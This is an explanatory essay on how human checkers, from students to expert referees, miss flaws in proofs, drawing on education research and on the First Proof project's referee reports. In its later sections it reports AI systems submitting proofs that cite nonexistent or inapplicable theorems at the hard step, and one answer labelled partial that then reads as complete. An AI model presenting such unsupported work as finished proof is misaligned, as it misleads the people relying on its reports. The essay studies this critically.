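# Why fluent step-by-step derivations mislead human checkers of AI-generated proofs

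## What it takes to check a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems that its readers already accept. Checking a proof means deciding whether the argument succeeds. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text how to continue a passage, now write proofs too, and some of their proofs are correct and new. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. On seven of them, expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade. The same systems also produced unsound proofs. A reader can find every line of such a proof plausible and accept it even though it does not establish its conclusion, partly because of how mathematicians write.

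Published proofs leave a great deal out. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018) describes a traditional style in which notation may be ambiguous, assumptions may go unstated and the argument may have logical gaps, all of which the reader must sort out. Papers also rely on theorems that everyone in a field knows, and newcomers learn which ones they may quote without proof by seeing what other papers quote. The topologist William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that in a field he knew, he read for the thoughts between the lines, and that he often felt he could write out the formal details himself more easily than decipher the author's. Reading this way is efficient, but a reader who supplies the missing parts may approve a better proof than the one on the page.

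The alternative is a formal proof, which Hales's *Formal Proof* (2008) defines as one where every inference goes back to the axioms, with no step left out. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The language allows only a fixed set of moves, as Harrison (2008) explains, so the check is mechanical. People rarely write formal proofs by hand because they can be extremely long. Hales cites a calculation that writing the number 1 in the primitive symbols of one well-known foundational system would take more than four trillion symbols.

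Omissions are normal in proofs, and most do no harm. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) describes the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of these gaps. An author may have worked through a step and left it out because the intended audience won't need it, or may never have verified it. Some steps in published proofs have never been verified by anyone, and interviews with mathematicians suggest that such gaps may not be rare but are mostly innocent. In other cases, the conclusion may not follow in the way the author had in mind. Authors can write "clearly" in any of these cases, so a checker may not be able to distinguish them from the text.

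A checker can therefore err in either direction. A false acceptance passes an argument that is in fact unsound; a false rejection refuses an argument that is in fact sound. Someone who objects to every omission will reject nearly all of the mathematical literature, and someone who forgives every omission will accept anything written in the right tone. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) draws the line with a two-part test. A gap counts as critical if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. Omitted routine algebra and citations of well-known theorems pass. The method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) turns the second half of that test into a procedure: try to write the step out at greater length, keeping its line of reasoning and ending at the same assertion,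 and suspect the step if the attempt fails. (The attempt may also fail because the checker is not good enough, which is one way to arrive at a false rejection.)

The location of a gap in a proof matters as much as its size. "By a standard argument" is harmless in a routine passage, but at the hard step, where the theorem's real difficulty lies, it can stand in for the entire theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees repeatedly found that machine-written proofs gave the least detail at that step.

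### A chain that proves less than it seems to

All of this concerns whether one line follows from another. An argument is locally valid if each step follows from what comes before it. It is globally sound if, as a whole, it proves the intended claim. The two can differ even in a school exercise.

The task is to solve √x = x − 6 over the real numbers, where √x means the non-negative square root.

1. √x = x − 6
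2. Square both sides: x = x² − 12x + 36
3. Collect terms: x² − 13x + 36 = 0
4. Factor: (x − 4)(x − 9) = 0
5. Hence x = 4 or x = 9

Every line follows from the one before, because equal numbers have equal squares, the algebra is right, and a product is zero only when one of its factors is. Substituting 9 into the original equation gives 3 = 3, so 9 is a solution. Substituting 4 gives 2 = −2, so 4 is not a solution, even though no line of the derivation is wrong.

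The five lines show that *if* x is a solution, *then* x is 4 or 9. To establish which numbers are solutions, the proof must also show that each number on the final list solves the equation, and it doesn't. Steps 3 to 5 happen to be reversible, but the squaring in step 2 is not, because −2 and 2 have the same square. The number 4 solves a different equation, −√x = x − 6, and squaring turns both equations into the same line 2, so the steps that follow are identical for both. One can repair the proof by substituting both candidates into the original equation, or by noting at the start that x − 6 equals a square root and so cannot be negative, which rules out 4.

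Each line of the argument follows from the one before, but the argument doesn't prove that the solutions are 4 and 9, so a checker who ticks the lines one at a time will wrongly accept it. Squaring can even produce an apparent solution to an equation that has none. *Radical Equations*, a classroom task from Illustrative Mathematics, includes the equation √(2x+1) + 5 = 2. Isolating the root and squaring gives 2x + 1 = 9, so x = 4. But the left side is 8 there, so the equation has no solutions. The task also includes a question about cubing both sides, which never adds false solutions because two different real numbers never have the same cube. Squaring and cubing look much alike on the page, so a reader has to check whether the step can be reversed.

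It is fair to say that this derivation has a faulty link, the unwritten one from "x is 4 or 9" to "4 and 9 are the solutions". A formal proof would have to include that link, and a proof assistant would reject it. If every step is valid all the way to the exact statement wanted, the whole proof is sound. In prose, every written step can be valid while the whole proof is unsound, because the step from the last line to the claim often goes unwritten and readers supply it without noticing. Very good readers do this too. Hales points out that Euclid's first proposition, the construction of an equilateral triangle, assumes that two circles through each other's centres meet, which Euclid's axioms do not guarantee.

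### The arithmetic of long chains

Length is a separate problem. If a proof needs all of its n steps, and each is independently sound with probability p, the whole proof is sound with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 0.37 when p = 0.99 and about 0.90 when p = 0.999. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) trace this argument back to Hume and note that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not.

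The same calculation applies to a checker's false objections. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to one sound step in a hundred, again independently. A flawless proof of 100 steps then gets through without an objection only 37% of the time. But if a proof contains a single bad step and the checker misses one bad step in ten, the chance of missing it is 10% however long the proof is. Because length raises the risk of a false objection but not the risk of missing a single flaw, anyone who reads long proofs has a reason to object less readily to each line.

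None of these figures should be taken as an estimate for real proofs. They rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

Per-step accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a whole proof is sound, because errors in different steps are not independent. An author who misunderstands a definition will misuse it everywhere, so errors cluster. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each correct with probability 0.99. If one misunderstanding spoils either every step or none, the proof is sound with probability 0.99. If no two errors ever occur together, the probability is zero.

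Some steps are also more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose a proof has 99 routine steps, each with a 0.9999 probability of being correct, and one hard step with a probability of 0.5. The probability that the whole proof is correct is a little under 0.5, and almost all of the risk comes from the hard step. A reader who gives every step equal attention wastes most of it on the routine ones.

The formula also treats every error as fatal, and many are not. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes looking through 51 reviews of published papers written by George Bergman, a mathematician who, he says, read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that exactly a third of the papers contained an error. The sample is small and comes from one reviewer, and a paper's theorems may still be true even if it contains a mistake. Under the test that Abouzaid and colleagues gave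 their referees, an error is a slip rather than a serious flaw if the referee is so sure a mathematician in the area could fix it that they would not need to see the fix.

Finally, real proofs are not single chains of steps. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematicians can be reliable at all given the arithmetic above, and part of his answer is redundancy. If there are three independent ways to reach a result, each with a 25% chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64. Viteri and DeDeo make a similar point about proofs with two independent lines of reasoning to the same claim. At a 1% error rate per step, a single chain of 100 steps fails about 63% of the time, while two independent 50-step routes, either of which is enough to prove the claim, both fail about 16% of the time.

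Viteri and DeDeo then model how belief spreads through such a network, with confidence passing from premises to conclusions and from plausible conclusions back to premises. They ran the model on 48 proofs written for the proof assistant Coq. At a 1% error rate per step, the average degree of belief in the final theorem was above 0.93 for every proof.

Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics set out in numbered propositions like Euclid's, scores 0.906. The model measures how well claims support each other, and false claims can do that too. Redundancy protects a proof only if the routes are independent and the checker has examined them, which gives stronger evidence than the feeling that everything fits.

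Avigad also suggests that mathematicians should want wrong proofs to be obviously wrong. He recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a computer algebra system's answer to a complicated sum. The answer was negative, even though every term was zero or more. Borwein counted this in the software's favour, since nobody would be tempted to believe the answer.

### Ways a proof can fail as a whole

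In the failures below, by contrast, each line can look right, and a checker has to compare the argument with the claim to find the fault.

- The argument runs in the wrong direction. The √x example does this, and so does any "proof" that starts from the claim, derives something true such as 0 = 0, and stops.
- A case is missing. To show that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p above 3, write p = 6k + 1. Then p² − 1 = 12k(3k + 1), and k(3k + 1) is always even, so the result follows. This is correct for 7, 13 and 19, but it leaves out 5, 11 and 17, which have the form 6k − 1. An induction without its first case is worse: if n = n + 1, then adding 1 to both sides gives n + 1 = n + 2, a perfectly valid step towards the conclusion that every number equals its successor.
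- The argument is circular. Students often find the limit of sin x / x at zero by differentiating top and bottom. The rule is a standard one and the answer, 1, is right, but the usual derivation of the derivative of sin x already depends on that limit.
- The proof establishes a weaker or different statement. Asked for one error bound that works for all inputs, an author may show that each input has some bound of its own. Every line can be true. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) guards against the crudest version with a separate check, before the main one, that the proof tackles the assigned problem at all.
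- A cited result does not exist, or does not apply. The second is easy to miss when the theorem is famous. A continuous function that goes from negative to positive must cross zero somewhere, and x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, so it has a root in between. Over the real numbers this is right. Over the fractions it is false, because no fraction squares to 2, and the theorem's name looks the same in both proofs.

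## How students and mathematicians read proofs

Catching failures like these takes more than reading the lines of a proof. Mathematics education researchers who study how people check proofs call the process "validation". Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, note that a validation is often much longer than the proof. The reader asks and answers questions, recalls definitions, builds small proofs of steps the author skipped, and has feelings of rightness or wrongness that are hard to put into words. Some of this is unconscious and therefore difficult to study.

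### What students accept

Selden and Selden asked eight undergraduates majoring in mathematics or mathematics education to judge whether four arguments written by other students proved that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Only one was a proof. At first the eight did no better than guessing, but they improved as the interviewer's questions made them reconsider. They focused on surface features such as notation and computation, and some gave weight to errors in a passage that didn't affect whether the argument worked.

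Students can know what a proof should look like and still fail to tell a valid one from an invalid one. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) cites an earlier study by Keith Weber in which few of the successful undergraduates tested believed that examples could prove a general claim, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. This suggests that the students' errors did not come simply from mistaking a few worked examples for a proof.

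Readers miss some errors in proofs because a line can be true without following from the lines before it. In "7 is odd, so 7 is prime", both statements are true, but the inference relies on the rule that all odd numbers are prime, which fails for 9. A reader who checks only whether each statement is true will miss the error.

In 2005, Lara Alcock and Weber studied how thirteen undergraduate mathematics majors read a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reports that only six of them rejected the proof, and only two of those six had a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting correct verdicts would therefore have overstated how many students found the flaw. Most of the students did not look for the rule connecting a new line to the earlier ones.

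Students also miss errors that no researcher planted. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) describes a course, reported by Zerr and Zerr in 2011, in which students used a worksheet to review each other's homework proofs. Of 105 first drafts, 52 were incorrect. The reviewers passed 38% of the incorrect drafts and fully dealt with the problems in only 35%. Only two of the 53 correct drafts received a suggestion that would have made the proof wrong. Zerr and Zerr's explanation was that students are used to seeing correct proofs and had never had to criticise one.

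### What an expert does at a line

A proof seldom states the rule, called a warrant, that justifies moving from one line to the next. According to Inglis and Alcock, someone reading line by line has to notice that a step needs a warrant, work out which one the author had in mind, and judge whether it is valid.

An argument that Weber wrote as a foil for his 2008 study, and that Inglis and Alcock used again, shows what this involves. The theorem says that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. It is true. The argument, slightly condensed, goes like this:

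1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
2. Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4. Then a leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
3. Any number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1.
4. Each of p₁, …, pₙ divides the product p₁p₂…pₙ but does not divide 4, so none of them divides a.
5. So a has no prime factor with remainder 1, which contradicts line 3.

Line 2 needs a warrant, which a reader can supply quickly. Multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 gives another number that leaves remainder 1, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Line 3 also needs a warrant, and the reader can try to prove the line or test it on examples. The numbers 5, 13 and 17 pass because each is prime, and 25 passes because it is 5 × 5. But 9 fails because it is 3 × 3, and 3 leaves remainder 3. Line 3 is therefore false, and the proof does not reach a contradiction.

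A reader who stopped after checking 5, 13 and 17 would have been reassured. Line 3 also closely resembles the true statement that any number with remainder 3 has a prime factor with remainder 3. A standard proof that there are infinitely many primes with remainder 3 depends on this fact, so someone who half remembers that proof could accept line 3 because it looks familiar.

Weber watched eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States think aloud as they judged proofs. They began with Selden and Selden's four student arguments, then judged up to four harder ones at the level of an advanced undergraduate number theory course. They sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of a step, sometimes reasoned more informally, and sometimes tried examples.

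Mathematicians sometimes settled on a justification clearly different from the one the author had intended. Inglis and Alcock observe that readers can only use their own justification to accept a step, since any good reason is enough for that. To reject a step for having a bad warrant, the reader needs to know which warrant the author meant.

In interviews for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011), mathematicians said they sometimes rely on the authority of others who have read a proof. They also described reading proofs line by line and in larger modules. Weber and Mejia-Ramos argue that non-deductive reasoning plays an important part in all three approaches.

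Shortcuts such as trying examples are sensible when the author is a competent colleague who probably had a reason for the step, but they are riskier when there may have been no reason. Examples give evidence that a line is true, but they can't show that it follows from the earlier ones.

Researchers can track eye movements to study how people read proofs without relying on what readers report. Inglis and Alcock asked 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University to judge six short arguments on a screen while cameras recorded where they looked. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but undergraduates spent 55% of theirs on the formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for about the same number of seconds, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic.

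The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. For the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the previous one, and returned. They compared steps that needed a warrant with steps that didn't, such as those that only introduce a definition. Mathematicians made on average 14.9 more of these back-and-forth moves where a warrant was needed, and undergraduates made 5.0 more. The undergraduates' difference was also statistically significant, so they may have noticed which steps needed a reason but put less effort into finding it.

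That reading of the data is plausible, though where people look is an imperfect measure of what they are thinking. Lilienthal and Schindler (2019) point out in *Current Trends in the Use of Eye Tracking in Mathematics Education Research* that someone who looks at one place for a long time may be struggling with it, calculating, or bored, and that people can look at something without registering it.

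Training can change how students read proofs. In a study that van Bommel summarises, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis taught students to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines or what they already knew. The trained students did significantly better on a comprehension test without spending significantly more time reading. The test measured how well they understood a given proof, so the result doesn't show whether they would have caught more flaws.

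### Where mathematicians disagree

Selden and Selden thought that mathematicians agree unusually well about whether a proof is correct. In their experience, two mathematicians who disagree will go through the argument together until they either accept an expanded version or find a mistake that neither can fix. Mathematicians reading alone agree less. Weber's eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of the four student arguments. Of the other two arguments, one had a single dissenter and the other had two.

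Inglis and Alcock's participants judged the same four arguments, followed by a calculus argument and the one about primes.

| Argument | What it does | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Undergraduates accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If 3 divides n², 3 divides n | Splits into odd and even cases, with muddled algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Same claim | Shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, neither is n² | 7 | 11 |
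| 3. Same claim | Writes n·n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Same claim | Assumes at the start that n is a multiple of 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x is ln x + c | Takes a limit of the formula for other powers of x | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | Relies on the false line about remainders | 0 | 8 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them in all 36 of their judgements, while the undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54. Most of the undergraduates accepted Argument 4, which assumes what it is supposed to prove.

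Five of the 12 mathematicians and seven of the 18 undergraduates rejected argument 2, the one that Selden and Selden considered a real proof. Expertise made a large difference to how often readers accepted clearly flawed arguments, but no visible difference to how often they rejected this one. One mathematician who rejected it said that the ingredients were there but the author hadn't put them in the right order or explained them.

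Whether Argument 3 counts as a proof depends on what the author may take for granted. By a standard theorem, a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A reader who lets the author use this theorem without mentioning it can accept the argument. But the claim to be proved is a special case of the theorem, so a stricter reader may think the author has skipped everything that needed proving.

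The mathematicians split evenly on Argument 5. One objected that it doesn't include definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm. Authors usually define the logarithm as the integral in question and derive the limits from there, while this argument does the reverse. She was still willing to bet that it worked. Another thought it "probably valid" but was uneasy about how many assumptions were hidden.

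Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreements. Some mathematicians may have seen problems that others missed, in which case a conversation would probably resolve the disagreement. Or they may hold different standards for how much a proof must spell out. Twelve participants are too few to show which explanation is right. In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus. They again found substantial disagreement, which they interpret as a difference in standards.

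The distinction matters for machine-written proofs because an unexplained jump at the hard step resembles arguments 3 and 5 more than argument 4. A reader may be unable to point to a false line. Whether the reader accepts the proof then depends partly on how much they are willing to fill in, and the mathematicians in these studies varied greatly in this.

### Do mathematicians look at the structure first?

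A missing case, or an argument that runs in the wrong direction, is easier to see from the overall shape of a proof than from any one line. Many mathematicians say they start with the shape. One of Weber's participants described reading through a proof "to get the flow of it" and then going back for the details. Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments for a 2014 follow-up, also titled *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. Of those who responded, 92% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal for the main ideas before reading it line by line.

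Inglis and Alcock did not see initial skimming in their eye-movement data. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it after half of their reading time, and the undergraduates after 66%. The pattern was nearly identical for argument 2, which has a more obvious structure because it is a proof by contradiction with two cases. One mathematician said after the experiment that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements during the experiment did not show this.

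Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the mathematicians had frequently skimmed. They objected to the use of averages because if someone skims some proofs and reads others slowly from the top, the average will look like steady reading. They therefore looked at individual readings, and judged that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of argument 5 within the first 30% of their reading time.

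In *Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock (2013) accepted that averages can hide variation but rejected the new analysis. They argued that it wrongly treated an early glance at the last line as evidence of a read-through. Eye trackers also record stray glances, for instance after a blink or head movement. For example, one mathematician's gaze landed on the last line of argument 5 after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51%. This person worked through the argument more or less in order for the first 60% of the time.

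A stray glance at the last line can make a reader seem to reach it too early, but never too late. A single early glance is therefore weak evidence of skimming, but a reader with no early glance almost certainly didn't skim. Inglis and Alcock examined the complete record for argument 5 and found that the fastest first read-through by any mathematician took about 30% of the reading time, which they thought would be odd to call skimming. They also objected that the readings were not statistically independent, because each mathematician contributed six.

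Both sides accepted that the proofs might have been too short to need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, asked ten mathematicians to each choose a research paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages. The participants read as if preparing to write a short published summary of the paper, and took between 17 and 65 minutes. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the reading time.

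None of the ten mathematicians skimmed in this sense. Five read roughly from beginning to end, and three did the same but then reread some sections. Another never got much beyond the introduction, which he had not understood, and the last spent much of the session writing notes. If half of all mathematicians skimmed, a sample of ten would include no skimmers about once in a thousand tries.

This is good evidence against quick skimming, but the mathematicians in the survey may still have been right about how they read. Inglis and Alcock concede that the mathematicians may have meant a slower kind of skimming. In that case, a whole session of up to an hour could be the skim, and the line-by-line reading would come later or not at all. Inglis and Alcock suggest that finding out would require long-term observation of mathematicians at work.

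Another limitation is that the participants were reading to understand a paper, not to check it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices who were asked to read for each purpose, and found negligible differences between the two. That makes the limitation less serious, although the proofs had to be simple enough for the novices.

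The order in which someone reads a proof is only indirect evidence of whether they check its structure. A reader who has gone from top to bottom can stop at the last line and ask whether the argument covered every case and proved the right statement, but an eye tracker would record only that they were looking at the last line.

### From these texts to machine-written ones

The mathematicians' perfect record on arguments 1, 4 and 6 is encouraging, but all three arguments are short and far below research level. Students wrote two of them, with mistakes that are not well hidden. Only argument 6 reads like competent mathematics with a single false line, which is closer to what someone checking an AI-generated proof has to worry about.

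Harder material slows experts down. Weber's mathematicians took five to twenty minutes in total on the four student arguments. He then allowed 45 minutes for the four advanced ones, and five of the eight mathematicians got through only two. The 2018 study used real research papers, but it recorded how people read them, not whether they noticed errors.

Weber also found that mathematicians validate a proof differently depending on whether they believe a student or a mathematician wrote it. His participants expected the first four arguments to come from students and the rest to resemble what a mathematician might submit to a journal. It isn't obvious which habits a reader would bring to a machine-written proof. People wrote all the arguments in these experiments, so the acceptance rates can't be applied to machine-written proofs, though the reading habits might still apply.

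Teachers have begun to use planted errors as exercises. *Scaffold-Write-Debug* (Malagoda Gamage, 2026) describes an introductory real analysis course in which 25 students had to find, explain and correct the errors in prepared proofs. One proof claims to show that x² approaches 4 as x approaches 2. For any tolerance ε, one must find a distance δ such that whenever x is within δ of 2, x² is within ε of 4. The faulty proof chooses δ = ε/|x + 2|. The algebra then works, because |x² − 4| = |x − 2||x + 2| < δ|x + 2| = ε.

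The mistake is that δ has to be fixed before anyone picks x, and this δ changes with x. (Taking the smaller of 1 and ε/5 repairs the proof, since |x + 2| is less than 5 whenever x is within 1 of 2.)

Malagoda Gamage recommends using mistakes that students might naturally make, because artificial or obvious ones can turn the exercise into guesswork. The article reports students' comments and the instructor's observations but gives no detection rates. Such rates would be an imperfect guide to how well people check machine-written proofs, because the students knew there was an error to find. Someone checking a machine-written proof has to decide whether it contains an error, and can stop looking at any point by accepting the proof.

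## Where referees find the flaws in machine-written proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians take problems they have solved but not yet published and test AI systems on them. For the second batch, from June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves, sent every answer to expert referees and published the reasons for each decision. These reasons show what experts object to in research-level proofs written by machines.

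Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, several public models solved none of them. Four systems then had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, meaning code that calls a language model repeatedly to draft, check and revise an answer. They came from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and at Princeton. One answer was lost to a technical fault, which left 39 to grade.

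Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the answers. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each answer to two or three referees. An editorial board then used the reports to give each answer one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Abouzaid and colleagues count the top two as passes. They told referees to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations, so a proof can pass even if it is unpleasant to read.

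### What the referees decided

The editors gave 17 passes, three major revisions and 19 rejections. Nine of the rejections went to the Princeton system, whose team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run. Without that system, the totals are 16 passes, three major revisions and ten rejections.

A rejected answer may not have been misleading. According to the editors, five of the 19 were openly presented as partial. One, on a problem in metric geometry, made real progress and included a clear statement that it did not reach the main result. Another was labeled partial at the start but then continued for much of its length as if it were complete, so a reader who skipped the opening could have missed the label. For four more, the editors' summaries don't make clear whether the answer was presented as a full proof.

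The remaining ten appear to be claimed proofs, although the editors rarely say so. In the labels below, the number is the problem and the letter is the system: A for ETH Zurich and Aarhus, B for UCLA, C for ChatGPT and D for Princeton.

| Answer | Subject | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1D | Computability theory | Tries to prove the opposite of the right answer |
| 3B | Probability | Relies on a false lemma, and the papers it cites do not seem to contain it |
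| 3C | Probability | Relies on two lemmas that the cited papers lack |
| 4C | Metric geometry | Cites a theorem that does not exist and is essentially the problem itself |
| 5C | Random differential equations | Cites a result as true everywhere when it is true almost everywhere |
| 6D | Lattice theory | Solves an easy case, then finishes with an unjustified claim |
| 8A | Matroid theory | Cites as known a fact that is not in the literature |
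| 8C | Matroid theory | Calls the crucial step standard and cites irrelevant works |
| 8D | Matroid theory | Tries to prove a false statement |
| 10D | Operator algebras | Starts from an invented definition |

In seven of the ten, the argument fails where it appeals to the literature (3B, 3C, 4C, 5C, 8A, 8C and 10D). The same problem occurs in 10C, one of the three answers that needed major revisions, where a referee complained that the answer cited a paper for the main technical result without any hint of how to apply it. The proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the numbers are small and come from short summaries of answers to only ten problems.

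In the editors' summaries, none of the five answers that were openly partial came from ChatGPT. OpenAI had supplied a prompt telling the model not to return until it had a complete proof. The lack of openly partial answers from ChatGPT may still be a coincidence, since only four of its answers were rejected.

Pass rates go out of date quickly. *Proof or Bluff*, a 2025 study of language models' written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that the models did poorly. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal level, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). By October 2026 the best system in First Proof's third batch had solved nine of ten research problems (First Proof, 2026). For a reader trying to catch the remaining unsound proofs, where an argument fails matters more than the pass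 rate.

### A citation in place of the hard step

Proofs that lacked detail at the hard step were often meticulous in the routine parts. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, called this an unusual "texture", with plenty of citations for the routine steps. The rejected answer 8C is a clear example. Its referees found the writing generally lucid. The answer spends a long time on easy material, but where the proof needs a substantial justification, it gives a vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments. Those arguments are not sufficient, and the works it cites are important in the field but unrelated to the claim.

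Answer 4C is more extreme. The problem, set by Larry Guth, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another that never enlarge the area of a surface. The task was to prove that, under certain conditions, the side lengths of the two boxes must satisfy at least one of two inequalities. The answer deduces this from a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributes to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper is real but contains no such statement. The deduction is trivial because the quoted theorem is essentially equivalent to the result to be proved.

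Someone reading 4C line by line would have seen a citation to a numbered proposition in a real paper on a closely related subject, written by the person who set the problem. The steps after the citation are correct, so checking each inference would have turned up nothing. The reader would have found the fault by opening the paper, or by comparing the quoted theorem with the claim and asking what was left to prove.

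The two rejected probability proofs, 3B and 3C, show how much of an argument can be missing when a proof omits a lemma. Take some coins that each come up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Give each coin a nonnegative weight so that the weights add up to 1, then add the weights of the coins that came up 1. The average total is p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

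Some values of p are easy to exclude. With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, both coins must come up 1, which has probability p² < p. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must come up 1. This has probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.352 at p = 0.4, so 0.4 fails as well.

The hard part is proving the inequality for p up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that extending the proof to 1/3 may be about as hard as fully proving a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

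Answers 3B and 3C cover the whole range by reducing it to two lemmas, which they attribute to published papers. The referees could not find either lemma in those papers. They constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas in 3B and noted that the corresponding lemma in 3C would imply a form of another conjecture that is still open. The reduction to the lemmas is straightforward, and in 3C it appears correct, so a checker can approve nearly every step even though the theorem remains unproved.

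Answer 3A claimed much less. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, with k a positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It passed, and the referees judged the mathematics correct and novel.

### "Almost everywhere" and "everywhere"

The error in 5C is harder to spot because the theorem the answer cites does exist, but in a slightly weaker form. The problem is whether an equation driven by random noise can have more than one steady state, meaning a probability distribution over the system's possible configurations that does not change over time. The answer correctly shows that there is at least one.

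To show that there is only one steady state, the proof uses the property that any set of configurations with probability zero under the steady state also has probability zero when the system starts from a given configuration. It is known that this property holds for almost every starting configuration, meaning all except a set to which the steady state gives probability zero. In 5C, the result appears as if it held for every starting configuration.

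A toy system shows what goes wrong. A point lies in the interval from 0 to 1. At each step it jumps to a uniformly random place in that interval, unless it is at exactly 0, where it stays forever. The uniform distribution is a steady state. The property holds from every starting point except 0, and a uniformly random point has probability zero of being exactly 0, so the property holds almost everywhere. But the system has a second steady state, in which the point is always at 0. If the property also held at 0, the point would have to leave 0, and this second steady state could not exist.

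Someone reading 5C line by line would have seen a real theorem cited, then a deduction that is valid if the answer states the theorem correctly. The answer's version differs from the actual theorem by the word "almost". The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The answer labels the cited property its "key point", so a reader would know where the difficulty was and might be reassured to find a citation there.

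In 5A, another system proved a technical estimate as its central lemma. The estimate leads to a property of the same general kind, and uniqueness follows from that property. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The people who set the problem had spent four to five weeks on their own solution, which used a different approach.

### Why the literature fails at that point

The systems may produce these bad citations because the same habit works well elsewhere. They did best when a problem resembled something already published. Three of them solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz on paper Möbius bands. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, said that the three problems no system solved tended to be further from anything in the literature. Johannes Schmitt,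 of the ETH team, said that in some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea that the human solution uses to complete the proof. In other cases the overall approach was right, but the systems could not work through all the details.

An author who can usually find the next step in a paper may look for one even when no such paper exists, but the referee reports cannot confirm this guess about the cause. They do show that needed citations were also missing. All three solutions to problem 2 followed Schwartz's argument closely, two of them down to its labels, but none credited him for it. Two did not cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the proof.

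Calling a result "standard" doesn't help a checker verify it. Answer 9A calls some results standard even though they come from recent papers, which it lists in its bibliography but doesn't cite where it uses them. The results are genuine and the proof passed. In 8C, the word stands in for the central part of the argument, which is missing. In either case, a reader has to look up the source or reconstruct the step.

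Sometimes looking things up is not enough. The disputed fact in 8A has two citations, but one paper proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, so they debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions. After a long time they had some ideas for a proof, but they agreed that a full one would take substantial work. By the test described earlier, a gap is critical if a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods, so this one was critical even if the fact is true.

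### Proofs of something else

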